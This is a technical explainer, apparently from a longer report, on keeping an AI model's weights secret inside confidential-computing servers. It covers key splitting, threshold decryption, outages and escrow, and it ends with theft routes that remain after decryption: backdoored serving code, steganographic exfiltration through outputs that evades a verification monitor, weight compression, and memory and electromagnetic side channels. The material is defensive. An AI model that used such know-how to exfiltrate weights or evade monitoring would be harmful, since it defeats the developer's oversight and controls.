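The cloud company CoreWeave offers a simpler arrangement, in which customers protect their stored data with keys from their own key systems, over which CoreWeave has no authority. This keeps the host out, but a thief who breaks into the customer's key store can still get everything. CoreWeave says it plans to protect data in use as well, starting with selected servers.

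### Two keys that must both be released

The simplest way to split the data key K uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The developer generates a random 256-bit string K_D and computes the host's part:

K_H = K ⊕ K_D

Each part looks random by itself, and XORing them gives the key, K = K_D ⊕ K_H. When an inference server starts, it goes through the usual attestation and key release twice, once with the developer's broker and once with the host's. Each broker applies its own release policy and sends only its own part. The VM then combines the two.

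A dishonest employee at the developer could add a malicious image to the developer's policy, but the image wouldn't get K_H unless the host also approved it. If the host sends the wrong part, the VM computes the wrong key and the weights fail authentication. The host can't choose a part that makes the VM accept tampered weights, because it doesn't know K_D. This holds only if the VM can recognise the developer's real broker.

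Wrapping the data key twice, once under each party's wrapping key, is a weaker way to split custody. A key service normally removes a layer on its own machines, so whichever service removes the last layer obtains the whole data key. If the host runs that service, the host gets the key the developer was trying to withhold.

The two brokers should also decide independently. If the host copies the developer's policy and uses the same verifier, one mistake can release both parts of the key. Each broker needs its own list of approved chips, since forged evidence may satisfy both verifiers.

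### Shamir sharing

With XOR, recovering the secret requires every part. With Shamir sharing, any shares will do as long as there are enough of them, for example any two of three. Two shares are enough in that example because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

In a small example, the secret is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo the prime 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The developer chooses a random slope, here 5, and draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret:

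f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

| Holder | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| Host | 2 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
| Outside company | 3 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

The developer's and host's shares give the slope: 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 gives f(0) = 16 − 5 = 11, the secret. The same calculation in one line is:

secret = 2 × 16 − 4 = 28 = 11 (mod 17)

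The host can't learn anything about the secret from its share alone, however much computing power it has. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope produces a share of 4 at x = 2, and the developer chose the slope at random.

For a real 256-bit data key, the developer would use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶. To require three shares instead of two, the developer would replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

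The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x, so the new shares are 2, 10 and 1. The developer's and host's new shares still give 2 × 2 − 10 = 11 modulo 17. A thief who stole the developer's old share, 16, and later gets the host's new one would compute 5 instead of 11. The refresh works only if the holders erase their old shares.

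In a two-of-three arrangement, the host and the outside company can recover the key to the model weights without the developer. To prevent this, the developer can first split K into K_D and K_H with XOR, keep K_D, and use Shamir sharing only for K_H. K then can't be recovered without K_D, so the developer needs a backup of K_D.

### Threshold decryption

Shamir sharing protects a secret in storage, but whoever combines the shares gets the whole secret. If that secret is a wrapping key for 20 model versions, a server that combines the shares to load one version can unwrap all 20 data keys. In threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption, and nobody has to rebuild the wrapping key.

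The example uses the same shares, but calculations on messages are now modulo 103. Since 9¹⁷ = 1 modulo 103, powers of 9 repeat every 17 steps, which matches the modulo 17 arithmetic of the shares.

1. The private wrapping key is 11, and the public key is 9¹¹ = 66.
2. To wrap a data key, the developer picks a random number, here 2, and computes 66² = 30. The developer encrypts the data key under a symmetric key derived from 30 and stores the result with the number 9² = 81.
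3. When an approved VM requests the data key, the developer's broker raises 81 to the power of its share and gets 81¹⁶ = 14. The host's broker gets 81⁴ = 34.
4. Each broker encrypts its result to the VM's attested public key and sends it.
5. The VM computes 14² ÷ 34 = 30 and unwraps the data key. Dividing by 34 here means multiplying by 100, because 34 × 100 = 1 modulo 103.

Step 5 applies the Shamir formula 2 × 16 − 4 in the exponents. The VM obtains 30, which unwraps this one data key, but it does not obtain the private key, 11. With numbers this small, it could find 11 by trial and error, but that is infeasible at real key sizes.

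In this version, the person who drew the line still knew the private key at the start. The holders can avoid that by generating the key together. Each holder draws its own random line, keeps one point on it, and sends one point to every other holder. Each then adds the points it receives to the one it kept. The private key is the sum of the lines' starting values, which nobody ever calculates.

An export or backup function can undo this protection by gathering the shares in one program, which creates the single copy of the key that the developer wanted to avoid. *How (non-custodial) key managers become custodians*, a blog post by the key-management company Cubist, lists key export among the cases where claims about split keys often fail.

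### Quorum approval in one key store

A key store can also hold the whole key and block certain operations until, say, two of three administrators approve them. This stops a dishonest administrator from acting alone and costs less than running two brokers. When an employee leaves, the developer only has to remove their name from the list of administrators.

Requiring approvals is weaker than splitting the key because only the store's software enforces them, and the key doesn't mathematically depend on them. An intruder who takes over the store can bypass the approval check. A court can order the company that runs the store to hand over the key, and the company may be able to override the approval rule, much as AWS Support can restore a default key policy.

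It is also impractical for people to approve a release every time one of 200 inference servers restarts. Quorum approval works better for policy changes, with automatic release to servers that meet the existing policy. The developer and the host can each require a quorum for changes to their own brokers' policies, so that no one person can change either policy alone.

### The serving machine still needs the whole key

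All of these methods end with the whole data key inside the serving TEE. In principle, two parties could use secure multiparty computation to decrypt the weights together without either having the key. But the 1 TB file contains 62.5 billion AES blocks, and even at an optimistic million blocks per second, decryption would take over 17 hours. The TEE would then have the plaintext weights anyway, so keeping the key from it would achieve very little.

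Splitting the key therefore protects it in storage and during release, but not while it is in use. An intruder who takes over an approved server after it starts can bypass both the developer and the host. The table assumes 20 model versions and a server that has loaded one of them.

| Arrangement | What an intruder in one key store gets | What an intruder in the server gets |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum approval in one store | All 20 data keys | The data key for the loaded version |
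| XOR parts of each data key | One part of each key | The data key for the loaded version |
| Shamir shares of a wrapping key | One share | The wrapping key and all 20 data keys |
| Threshold decryption | One share | The data key for the loaded version |

The intruder in the server can also request other data keys if the release policies allow it. For one developer with a few models, splitting each data key with XOR seems the best choice, since it is easy to audit and doesn't expose a shared wrapping key. Threshold decryption is more attractive with many data keys, because the developer doesn't have to split each one.

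### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a format in which a developer and a custodian both sign the conditions for releasing a model's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that WCM comes with a specification, a Python toolkit and 91 public tests.

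OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, the approved measurements of the serving image and the hardware evidence the broker requires. The broker ties the evidence to the request and encrypts the model key to an attested public key, as Trustee does. A developer can also link the manifest to a separate signature that shows who published the weights.

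WCM splits control of the policy, but the release process that Siddique describes doesn't split the key. The custodian runs the key-release service, so a dishonest custodian with access to the key could presumably release it without following the manifest. If the custodian is also the customer operating the servers, requiring two signatures provides much less protection than splitting the key in two. The developer could instead run that service, or combine WCM with two-key release.

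The design also requires a running server to renew its authorisation regularly. If the authorisation lapses, the server must stop serving and wipe its key. This could limit how long a customer can use a model after an agreement ends, but Siddique says deployment teams still have to connect the mechanism to the serving software and a suitable clock. He also says the Python code can't by itself prove that a production server has erased its memory.

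The public demonstration tests the policy logic. In Siddique's run, the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused to release it for an altered measurement, but the evidence was synthetic and no weights were loaded. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. That is more relevant to a real deployment, but it is the company's own account.

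Neither Siddique's article nor Help Net Security's report names a model developer that has adopted WCM. Help Net Security calls it an open standard, while Siddique calls it a proposed approach with a specification that hasn't reached version 1.0. His description seems more accurate at this stage.

### Two owners with assets in one TEE

Sometimes the client and the model owner each have a secret to protect. A hotel company, for example, might want to send private conversations to a specialised model whose owner wants to hide its weights. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service for this situation. LoRA adapts a public model by adding a small set of trained weights, called an adapter. The client owns the input, another company owns the adapter, and a cloud operator runs the machine.

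1. The client and the adapter's owner each open a separate TLS connection to the same confidential VM and send a fresh challenge.
2. For each connection, the VM puts a hash in the report data that covers the challenge, its TLS public key, the session identifier, the party's role, the workload's identity and the boot log.
3. Each party checks the evidence against its own policy and signs the hash to prove its role. A client therefore can't use its connection to supply an adapter key.
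4. The owner sends the adapter's decryption key, and the client sends its input.
5. The VM decrypts the adapter, runs the model and returns the answer only to the client.

Neither party has to trust the other's policy, because each can refuse to send its own secret. This matches NVIDIA's separation between the model provider and the data owner. But both secrets are in one VM, so an attacker who breaks into it can get the adapter and the client's input.

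The client also needs to know that the VM uses the approved model. If the loader checked a file and then opened it again, an attacker who could write to that location might replace the file between the two steps. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the loader pass the checked bytes directly from memory to the inference software. A read-only image gives the same protection.

They tested the service on real TDX hardware with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and no confidential GPU. The parties' checks rejected altered programs and boot settings before either secret left its owner. In 400 test dialogues, the service produced exactly the same tokens as ordinary inference in the same VM and took about 0.9% longer. Because both ran in that VM, the figure does not include any slowdown from TDX itself.

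The cloud platform reported an out-of-date TCB, and the experiment's policy accepted it. A cautious owner would have refused to send the key. The evidence covers the VM's TLS public key but apparently no secret from the individual connection, so the design may be vulnerable to the same relay attack as other attested TLS products. To use the design for the 1 TB model, the developer would have to add GPU evidence to both parties' checks.

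## Outages, lost keys and recovery

Splitting a data key between the developer's broker and the host's makes the key harder to steal, but then no inference server can start unless both brokers are working. Even with one broker, starting a server depends on services run by several companies.

### What has to work when a server starts

The table lists what an AMD server with NVIDIA GPUs needs before it can decrypt the 1 TB model.

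| Needed at startup | Usually run by | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody releases the data key |
| Verifier | Developer, cloud provider or Intel | The key service gets no verdict on the evidence |
| CPU certificates and revocation lists | AMD | The verifier can't check the CPU's signature |
| GPU reference values and certificate status | NVIDIA | The verifier can't judge the GPUs |
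| Reference values for the guest image | Developer | The launch measurement matches nothing |
| Network | Host and internet providers | The messages don't arrive |

The GPU row covers more than one service. NVIDIA (2025) lists its verifier, reference values and certificate status separately on its status page. Intel Trust Authority can check GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of calling NVIDIA's, but Intel says the local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

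When every service has to work, the availabilities multiply. For four services that each work 99.9% of the time:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

A year has 8,760 hours, so no server can start during about 35 of them. With all six rows at 99.9%, the total is 52 hours. The multiplication assumes the services fail independently. If all four always failed together, the total would be under 9 hours, but none could serve as a backup for another.

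During these hours, servers can't start, but those that already have the key keep running. If each of the 200 servers restarts once a month, about ten of the year's 2,400 starts would fall during an outage. A power cut at the host's site during an outage would be worse, because all 200 servers would need to restart and none could.

AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* (2022) commits to 99.999% availability a month in each region, which allows about 26 seconds of downtime. If AWS misses the target, the customer gets credit towards future KMS bills. The commitment excludes external key stores and keys that customers make inaccessible themselves. Raising one of the four services to 99.999% only reduces the 35 hours of downtime to 26. The less reliable services may have no availability commitment. For example, NVIDIA (2025) offers its free attestation services for research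 and development "AS-IS", without enterprise support.

### Outages on record

The incidents below come from Google Cloud's *Incident affecting Cloud Key Management Service* (2020), a later notice from Google Cloud (2022), Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) and ByteHR's *Azure Key Vault Service Incident* (2026). Phala hosts confidential VMs, and ByteHR is an Azure customer.

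| Date | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2020 | Google Cloud KMS, during a wider Google incident | 35 min |
| 31 March 2022 | Google Cloud KMS in the US multi-region | 2 h 58 min |
| 29–30 August 2025 | Evidence generation on one Phala host | 3 h 21 min |
| 19–20 October 2025 | New server launches in AWS's Northern Virginia region | About 14 h |
| 3 February 2026 | Azure's managed identity service in two US regions | About 6 h |
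| 25 August 2026 | Azure Key Vault in Southeast Asia | 1 h 48 min |

The failure was often in a service that key release depends on, rather than in the key service itself. In the AWS outage, running servers stayed healthy, but new ones failed to launch, and the service that issues temporary credentials returned errors. An enclave needs those credentials, as well as valid attestation evidence, to get its key. In a similar failure in June 2025, a faulty automated update stopped Google from authorising requests, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). Google's key release depends on exchanging an attestation token for an ordinary credential.

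The Azure failure in February began during the recovery from another outage. A backlog of queued operations overwhelmed the identity service in East US, and aggressive retries then overwhelmed it in West US. Microsoft added capacity twice without success, then removed all traffic and restored it gradually. Inference servers should therefore wait a random and growing interval between key requests, or 200 of them could keep a recovering broker down.

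At Phala, the Intel service that produces signed quotes stopped on one host. Confidential VMs on that host could not get attestation evidence, and new ones could not start. Phala had no alarm for this and found out from a customer 71 minutes later. Restarting the service fixed it. A test attestation on every host every few minutes would have caught the fault much sooner.

Microsoft reports that during a failure in its Azure OpenAI service on 29 September 2026, automation restarted instances of a backend service that couldn't reach their database, because their health check required that connection. The restarts left fewer instances to handle the load. An inference server whose health check depends on the broker could fail in the same way. The restart would erase a usable key from memory, and the server couldn't get another until the broker came back.

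### Locked out by an update

The most common outage is probably one that the developer or the host causes. Suppose the developer rolls out the patched guest from the sealing example without adding its measurement, 5d08..., to the release policy. Nothing fails at first, because the broker checks evidence only when a server requests the key. Then the broker refuses the key to every server that restarts with the new image.

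GPU updates carry the same risk. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes failures that occur when the company's reference value service has no match for a driver or GPU firmware version. If NVIDIA has revoked the version, it tells the user to switch to another.

Attestation can fail even when nobody has changed any software. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a healthy GPU can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch after diagnostics. Upgrading the driver is the right fix. Loosening the GPU test would be a serious mistake, because an attack could produce the same message.

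Vendors can also schedule changes that make attestation fail. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services, which had allowed access without API keys, would require them from 15 August 2025, so any verifier without a key would lose access that day. Intel says that a processor past the end of its servicing life will no longer get a positive attestation result if the verifier uses Intel's newest data.

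To avoid a lockout, the developer can run a trial before the usual period in which the policy accepts both the old and the new measurement:

1. Add 5d08... to a trial policy that releases only a dummy secret. Otherwise the trial policy should match the production one.
2. Start one updated server of each hardware type and have it request the dummy secret. This tests the certificates, the GPUs and the network along with the measurement.
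3. Add 5d08... to the production policy alongside the old guest's a41c..., and update five servers before the rest.

Keeping a41c... for perhaps two weeks lets the developer go back to the old image if the new one fails. If the update fixes a flaw that exposes keys, the developer should remove a41c... immediately, even though servers then can't restart until the operator updates them.

Operators also need to tell a lockout from an outage, because retrying helps only with an outage. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a measurement mismatch should produce a denial with a reason code, and a key-service failure should produce a denial or dependency error with the key's ID, the policy version and the requester's identity.

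### Caching against revocation

A verifier that stores copies of certificates and revocation lists can keep working during a short outage at AMD or Intel. Production systems have to store copies of Intel's data, because Intel's terms of use don't allow them to fetch it during each check.

Relying on a stored revocation list delays revocation. Anjuna trusts a stored AMD list for 24 hours by default, or less if AMD's own expiry time comes first. If the verifier fetched the list at 09:00 and AMD revokes a chip's certificate at 09:05, someone with that chip's signing key can still pass the check until 09:00 the next day. Removing the chip from the developer's own list of approved chips blocks the machine without this delay if the broker reads that list at every request.

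Fetching a new list only when the old one expires wastes much of the cache's benefit. With a 24-hour cache and a three-hour outage at AMD, the list has a one-in-eight chance of expiring during the outage. Anjuna refuses attestation if it can't get a current list, so servers would fail to start. A better approach is to fetch a list every 12 hours and trust it for 24. Any outage shorter than 12 hours then does no harm, and the verifier normally learns of a revocation within 12 hours.

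Other cached items behave differently:

- A chip's certificate stays useful until a firmware update, when the server needs one for its new version. Operators can install certificates on the host in advance, as Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* explains. The host doesn't have to be honest, because AMD signed them.
- A cached Trustee token doesn't help a restarted server. The token is tied to a temporary key pair, and the private half disappeared with the old VM.
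- A broker can cache the data key itself, in case the secret store behind it fails. Deleting the key from the store then has no effect until the broker's copy expires. A sealed copy on the inference server is worse, since it may never expire.

The verifier should keep its cache on disk. According to Microsoft, in the September Azure OpenAI failure a routine deployment emptied a service's caches at a busy hour, which combined with two other defects to raise backend traffic to about 20 times normal.

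### Deleted wrapping keys

If an administrator deletes the wrapping key, every data key encrypted only with it is lost. The major cloud providers therefore enforce a waiting period before a deletion becomes final.

| Service | Waiting period | Default | Can an administrator cut it short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | No |
| Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
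| Google Cloud KMS | 1 to 120 days | 30 days | No, the period is fixed when the key is created |

Customers choose a value within these limits, so the setting on each key matters more than the default. Containment Chamber's template, for example, uses the AWS minimum of seven days. On Azure, purge protection should be on for any key that protects weights, because otherwise one administrator with enough permissions can delete and purge the key on the same day.

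A waiting period before a key is deleted helps only if someone notices the pending deletion. A key awaiting deletion can't decrypt anything, and the resulting errors would normally alert someone, but inference servers need the key only at startup. If none of them restarts for a week, a seven-day waiting period can pass without an error. The developer should set an alarm for deletion requests and have a test enclave unwrap a dummy data key every day.

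Disabling a key is a safer first step because an administrator can reverse it. Containment Chamber recommends disabling a retired key immediately, then checking that KMS rejects a test decryption before relying on the change.

A developer who loses a wrapping key may still be able to recover the model. If they have the plaintext weights, they can encrypt them again under a new data key and redistribute them, which takes several hours. It takes less work to wrap the 32-byte data key a second time in advance, under a key in another account with different administrators. That second key needs an equally strict release policy.

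### Attestation rules in a second region

The backup should be in another region, because services in the same region often fail together. Microsoft reported failures to retrieve secrets from Key Vault and problems scheduling pods on its Kubernetes service during an incident in West US on 7 February 2026. Microsoft's *Azure services intermittent unavailability in West US* lists both Managed HSM and Dedicated HSM among the affected services, so switching from one to the other might not have helped. Google Cloud reported that an incident affecting Cloud KMS was limited to us-west1.

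Developers have to prepare the second region before they need it. When Teban, a customer, reported slow decryption after the June 2025 outage in *High response times on some KMS decrypt method calls*, a reply suggested creating a new key in another location. A new key can't unwrap data keys that the old one wrapped, so this works only for a developer who still has access to the data keys. Google's multi-region keys avoid the problem, though the 2022 outage began with crashes in just one metropolitan area of the US multi-region.

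A key copied to another region doesn't always keep its release policy. On AWS, each copy of a wrapping key has its own key policy. If the developer doesn't supply one, AWS attaches the default, which lets the account's IAM administrators allow decryption without attestation. An Azure release policy identifies its verifier by web address, so it should list the second region's verifier as an alternative. Line 9 of the worked policy would block every server in the second region until the developer added those servers' chips to the approved list.

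A failover test should therefore repeat the policy's negative tests in the second region as well as checking that the model starts.

### Emergency access

If the broker's storage fails or a vendor's service stays down for days, the developer may need another way to get the key. Any such route can also let someone bypass attestation.

| Design | How it becomes a way round attestation | How to make its use visible |
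|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of the data key | Anyone who opens the safe can decrypt the weights on a laptop | Numbered tamper-evident seals, two people at every opening, regular inspections |
| Escrow agent | A dishonest or deceived agent hands over the key | The agent must notify several named people at the developer before any release |
| Quorum of shares | Enough holders can meet and rebuild the key in private | Each holder records every request in a log that the others can read |
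| Second release policy | A machine that meets only the weaker rules gets the key | A separate key path, with an alarm on every request |

Only the second policy leaves a record automatically, because the broker still handles the release. With the other three, the key may end up in plaintext outside any TEE, where no log can show how often someone used it. A broken seal on the envelope shows that someone opened it, but not whether they copied the contents.

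For most developers, the best approach is probably to keep an offline backup of the key that no one person can open, and to use it only to rebuild the broker. The new broker then applies the normal release policy, so the developer never has to send the key to an unattested machine, even in an emergency. The developer should rebuild the broker in an isolated TEE and destroy any temporary plaintext copy of the key.

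When a vendor's service is down but the broker still works, it makes sense to use a second policy that relaxes one test and keeps the rest. If NVIDIA's certificate status service fails, the policy could accept a three-day-old response for the GPUs while still requiring the approved launch measurement, chip and debug setting. Anjuna's temporary suspension of revocation checks follows this pattern. Accepting any machine during an incident would give attackers a reason to cause one.

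Emergency access can also depend on the system that has failed. Microsoft reports that on 22 December 2025, its service for temporarily activating administrator roles had errors for more than ten hours, and that approvals of those activations were also affected. An administrator who needed such a role to repair a release policy might have been unable to activate it. During the October 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours, and AWS Support is the last resort for a key whose policy has locked everyone out. The developer should rehearse the emergency access procedure without the cloud provider's usual login and support systems.

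### When the developer fails or withdraws

A bank that runs the 1 TB model in its own data centre has the ciphertext but not the key. If the developer goes bankrupt and its broker shuts down, the bank's servers keep running the model until they restart. The bank then loses the model permanently, because it never had the plaintext weights.

An escrow agreement can prevent this. An outside agent holds what the bank would need and releases it after a specified event, such as the developer's insolvency. The simplest version gives the bank the data key, but then the bank can copy the weights, which creditors may regard as the developer's most valuable asset. It would be better for the agent to run a standby broker with the developer's release policy, so that the bank could keep using the model without seeing the key. If the developer and host had split the key, the agent would hold a copy of the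 developer's part and send it only to attested VMs.

The agent needs more than the key, however. The bank will eventually need a security update to the guest, and someone will have to approve the updated guest's new measurement. The agent therefore needs the guest's source code and build instructions, and the authority and skill to change the reference values. Otherwise the bank must either install the first update and be locked out, or refuse updates and leave known flaws in place. If running servers have to renew their authorisation, as in OPAQUE's design, the agent must also be able to renew it.

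Escrow is harder to design for a developer that deliberately withdraws access than for one that goes bankrupt. A developer may stop releasing keys because the bank hasn't paid, a court has ordered it to, or the model has turned out to be dangerous. An escrow that activates whenever the broker is unreachable would override all of these decisions, and the bank could trigger it by blocking its own network connection. The escrow agent should instead require outside evidence, such as a court filing, and give the developer time to object. During that time, the agent could allow existing servers to restart but no new ones to start, so that a crash doesn't cut the bank off before the dispute is resolved.

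The bank should also insist on a yearly test in which an approved server starts up using only the agent's broker. An agent can hold the wrong key for years without anyone noticing, and by the time the bank needs the key, there may be nobody left who can supply the right one.

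## What key release cannot protect once the weights are decrypted

An inference server that restarts once a month requests its data key about twelve times a year. Each time, the broker decides once whether to release the key, based on evidence that is a few seconds old. The server then keeps the plaintext weights of the 1 TB model in GPU memory for 30 days, and the release policy has no effect during that time.

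An attacker who can't get the key may wait until an approved server has decrypted the weights. The attacker could then exploit a flaw in the serving code, use a backdoor that an insider got approved, read secrets from the hardware, tap the links between GPUs, or reconstruct the model from its answers. A server can also accidentally leak the key or the weights through logs and crash dumps.

### Flaws and backdoors in approved code

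The serving program has to read the weights to run the model, so anyone who takes over the program can read them too. An outsider might do this by sending a request that exploits a bug in how the program handles input.

An insider who can get code approved can add a few lines that send the weights out, without needing to exploit a bug. A second person who rebuilds the image from source may miss a backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake.

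*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) assumes the worst case, that the attacker already controls the inference server. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). To detect this, a separate trusted server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed and flags tokens that the real model was very unlikely to choose. The check has to allow for small differences between runs of the same calculation.

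In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. (They print "Gb", but the arithmetic works only with gigabytes.) They calculated this limit and didn't carry out a theft. They also give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms staff would have to investigate.

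The check works against both bugs and backdoors, as long as the insider can't also change the server that runs it. But that server needs its own copy of the weights and must receive users' prompts, so it is one more machine that needs attestation and a data key.

### Sending out 1 TB

Through a channel that carries 1 MB/s, the 1 TB file takes more than a week to leave:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

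The developer can lengthen the time needed to copy the weights out by limiting outbound traffic, and the attacker can shorten it by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed models further than is usual for inference, because a thief can repair the model afterwards with more training. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, but for 16-bit weights it is nearer 14-fold.

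The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. It received 50 million tokens of repair training instead of 1 billion, which may explain part of the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might withstand 160-fold compression, but they measured only the error in its weights, not whether the model still worked.

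The table shows how long the theft takes if the 1 TB model has 16-bit weights.

| Outbound limit | No compression | 3.01 bits per weight | 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 2.2 days | 20 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 22 days | 8 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 218 days | 83 days |

If the developer already serves the model with 4-bit weights, an attacker who compresses them to 1.15 bits makes them only 3.5 times smaller. But if the weights are 16-bit, the compression is 14-fold and would cut Rinberg and colleagues' 200 days to about two weeks.

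A strict limit is realistic for a text service. At six bytes per word, 10 kB/s carries about 1,700 words per second. Speech needs much more, since a single 128 kbit/s audio stream uses 16 kB/s.

The limit has to cover the whole fleet. If each server can send 1 MB/s, an attacker who controls all 200 can send a different part of the file from each one at the same time and finish in 83 minutes.

Someone other than the attacker also has to enforce the limit. A limit at the edge of the data centre slows down a remote intruder or a dishonest employee of the developer. It does nothing against a host that exploits a backdoored image, because the weights only have to move from the VM to ordinary memory on the same machine. That takes 100 seconds at 10 GB/s, which is about the rate for copying data to one confidential GPU.

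Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that an attacker finishes before anyone notices. Their formula for the number of days is:

days = compressed size ÷ (daily traffic per account × number of accounts × share usable for hidden data)

One estimate assumes a 3.6 TB model and an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts. Each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, and a tenth of that can carry hidden data. The theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the attack each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. These figures depend heavily on the number of accounts, which would be far smaller for a model that serves one bank.

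A watermark can help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer's weights, which took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU, and they could still read the label after fine-tuning the model. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Each confidential VM could add its own label just after decryption to show which server a stolen copy came from.

### Repeating attestation while the server runs

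The broker can request new evidence from a running server every hour and instruct it to wipe the key and the weights if a check fails. These checks catch changes that appear in the evidence, such as a GPU that has left confidential mode. They also let the developer apply a stricter policy to servers that already have the key, for example after raising the minimum firmware version or removing a chip from the approved list.

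Repeated attestation checks miss most break-ins, however. The processor hashes the image only while loading it, so every later report has a new nonce and signature but the same launch measurement, a41c..., even if an attacker has injected code into the serving program. Hashing the VM's memory again would help little, since a running program constantly changes its own memory.

Intel TDX's run-time registers can record programs that start after the guest launches. But software inside the guest has to record them, and an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can start a program without doing so.

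Even a failed check may come too late to stop a theft. Hourly checks give the developer about 278 chances to interrupt a theft that takes 11.6 days, but probably none to interrupt one that takes 100 seconds. A guest under the attacker's control can also ignore the instruction to wipe its memory. Cutting the server's network connection from outside is more reliable, if the developer controls the network.

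Regular restarts also help. A restart erases everything in the VM's memory, including injected code, and the processor measures the image again. The attacker then has to break in again, but can use the same flaw unless the developer has fixed it. Each restart takes the server out of service while it reloads the weights.

### Reading secrets from the hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the memory device for *TEE.fail*, the attack behind the forged Intel evidence, for less than $1,000. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The attack recovered Intel's attestation keys, as well as signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server. Chuang and colleagues don't report recovering any model weights.

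The method works better on keys than on weights. Intel (2025) describes it as building a dictionary of ciphertexts for low-entropy data, meaning data with few possible values. The signing software fetched entries from a small table, and each fetch revealed a few bits of the key. Weights vary much more. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) counted 5,106 possible values for a 16-bit weight in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight such weights, which gives about 2⁹⁸ combinations, far too many for a dictionary.

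The guest's temporary private key may be more exposed, because Chuang and colleagues also extracted a key-exchange key from an SGX enclave. If the same approach worked on the guest's key, an attacker could unwrap the data key and decrypt the stored file without reading any weights from memory.

GPUs also give off electromagnetic signals that depend on the weights. Horvath and colleagues held a probe close to the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small edge device, and recovered weights from a two-layer image-recognition network. They then measured signals from a gaming GPU running Llama 3.2 1B from a metre away, through glass. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed they already knew the seven weights before each one. With 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of the 5,106 candidates.

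That falls far short of stealing a model. Without the seven known weights, recovering each weight takes a search of up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, and the 1 TB model has 500 billion weights. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting a full model remains a challenge and that the long-range attack isn't practical yet. Metal shielding would stop the long-range version. The risk is greater for a small adapter on top of a public model, because the thief needs only the adapter's weights. Neither test involved a TEE, but memory encryption wouldn't stop this kind of leak, because the signals come from the units that calculate with plaintext.

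Other side channels have revealed even less so far. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips that lets one tenant spy on another through a shared GPU. It distinguished ten types of workload with 94% accuracy but recovered no weights. A developer can avoid this sharing by renting whole GPUs. Still, worse results may be absent partly because there has been little research. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds that nobody has systematically studied side channels specific to language models inside TEEs.

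### Links between GPUs

The GPUs that share the 1 TB model constantly exchange intermediate results, and some loaders also copy weights from one GPU to another. On H100s, NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, is unprotected in confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, says that secure traffic between H100s has to go through the host computer instead. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink, according to both this study and Asad and Grunseid. Neither paper demonstrates an attack on a link or the theft of weights through one.

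The 2025 study also says Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory, which contradicts two of the sources on model loading. The study doesn't settle the disagreement, because no cloud provider offered the relevant GPU in confidential mode at the time.

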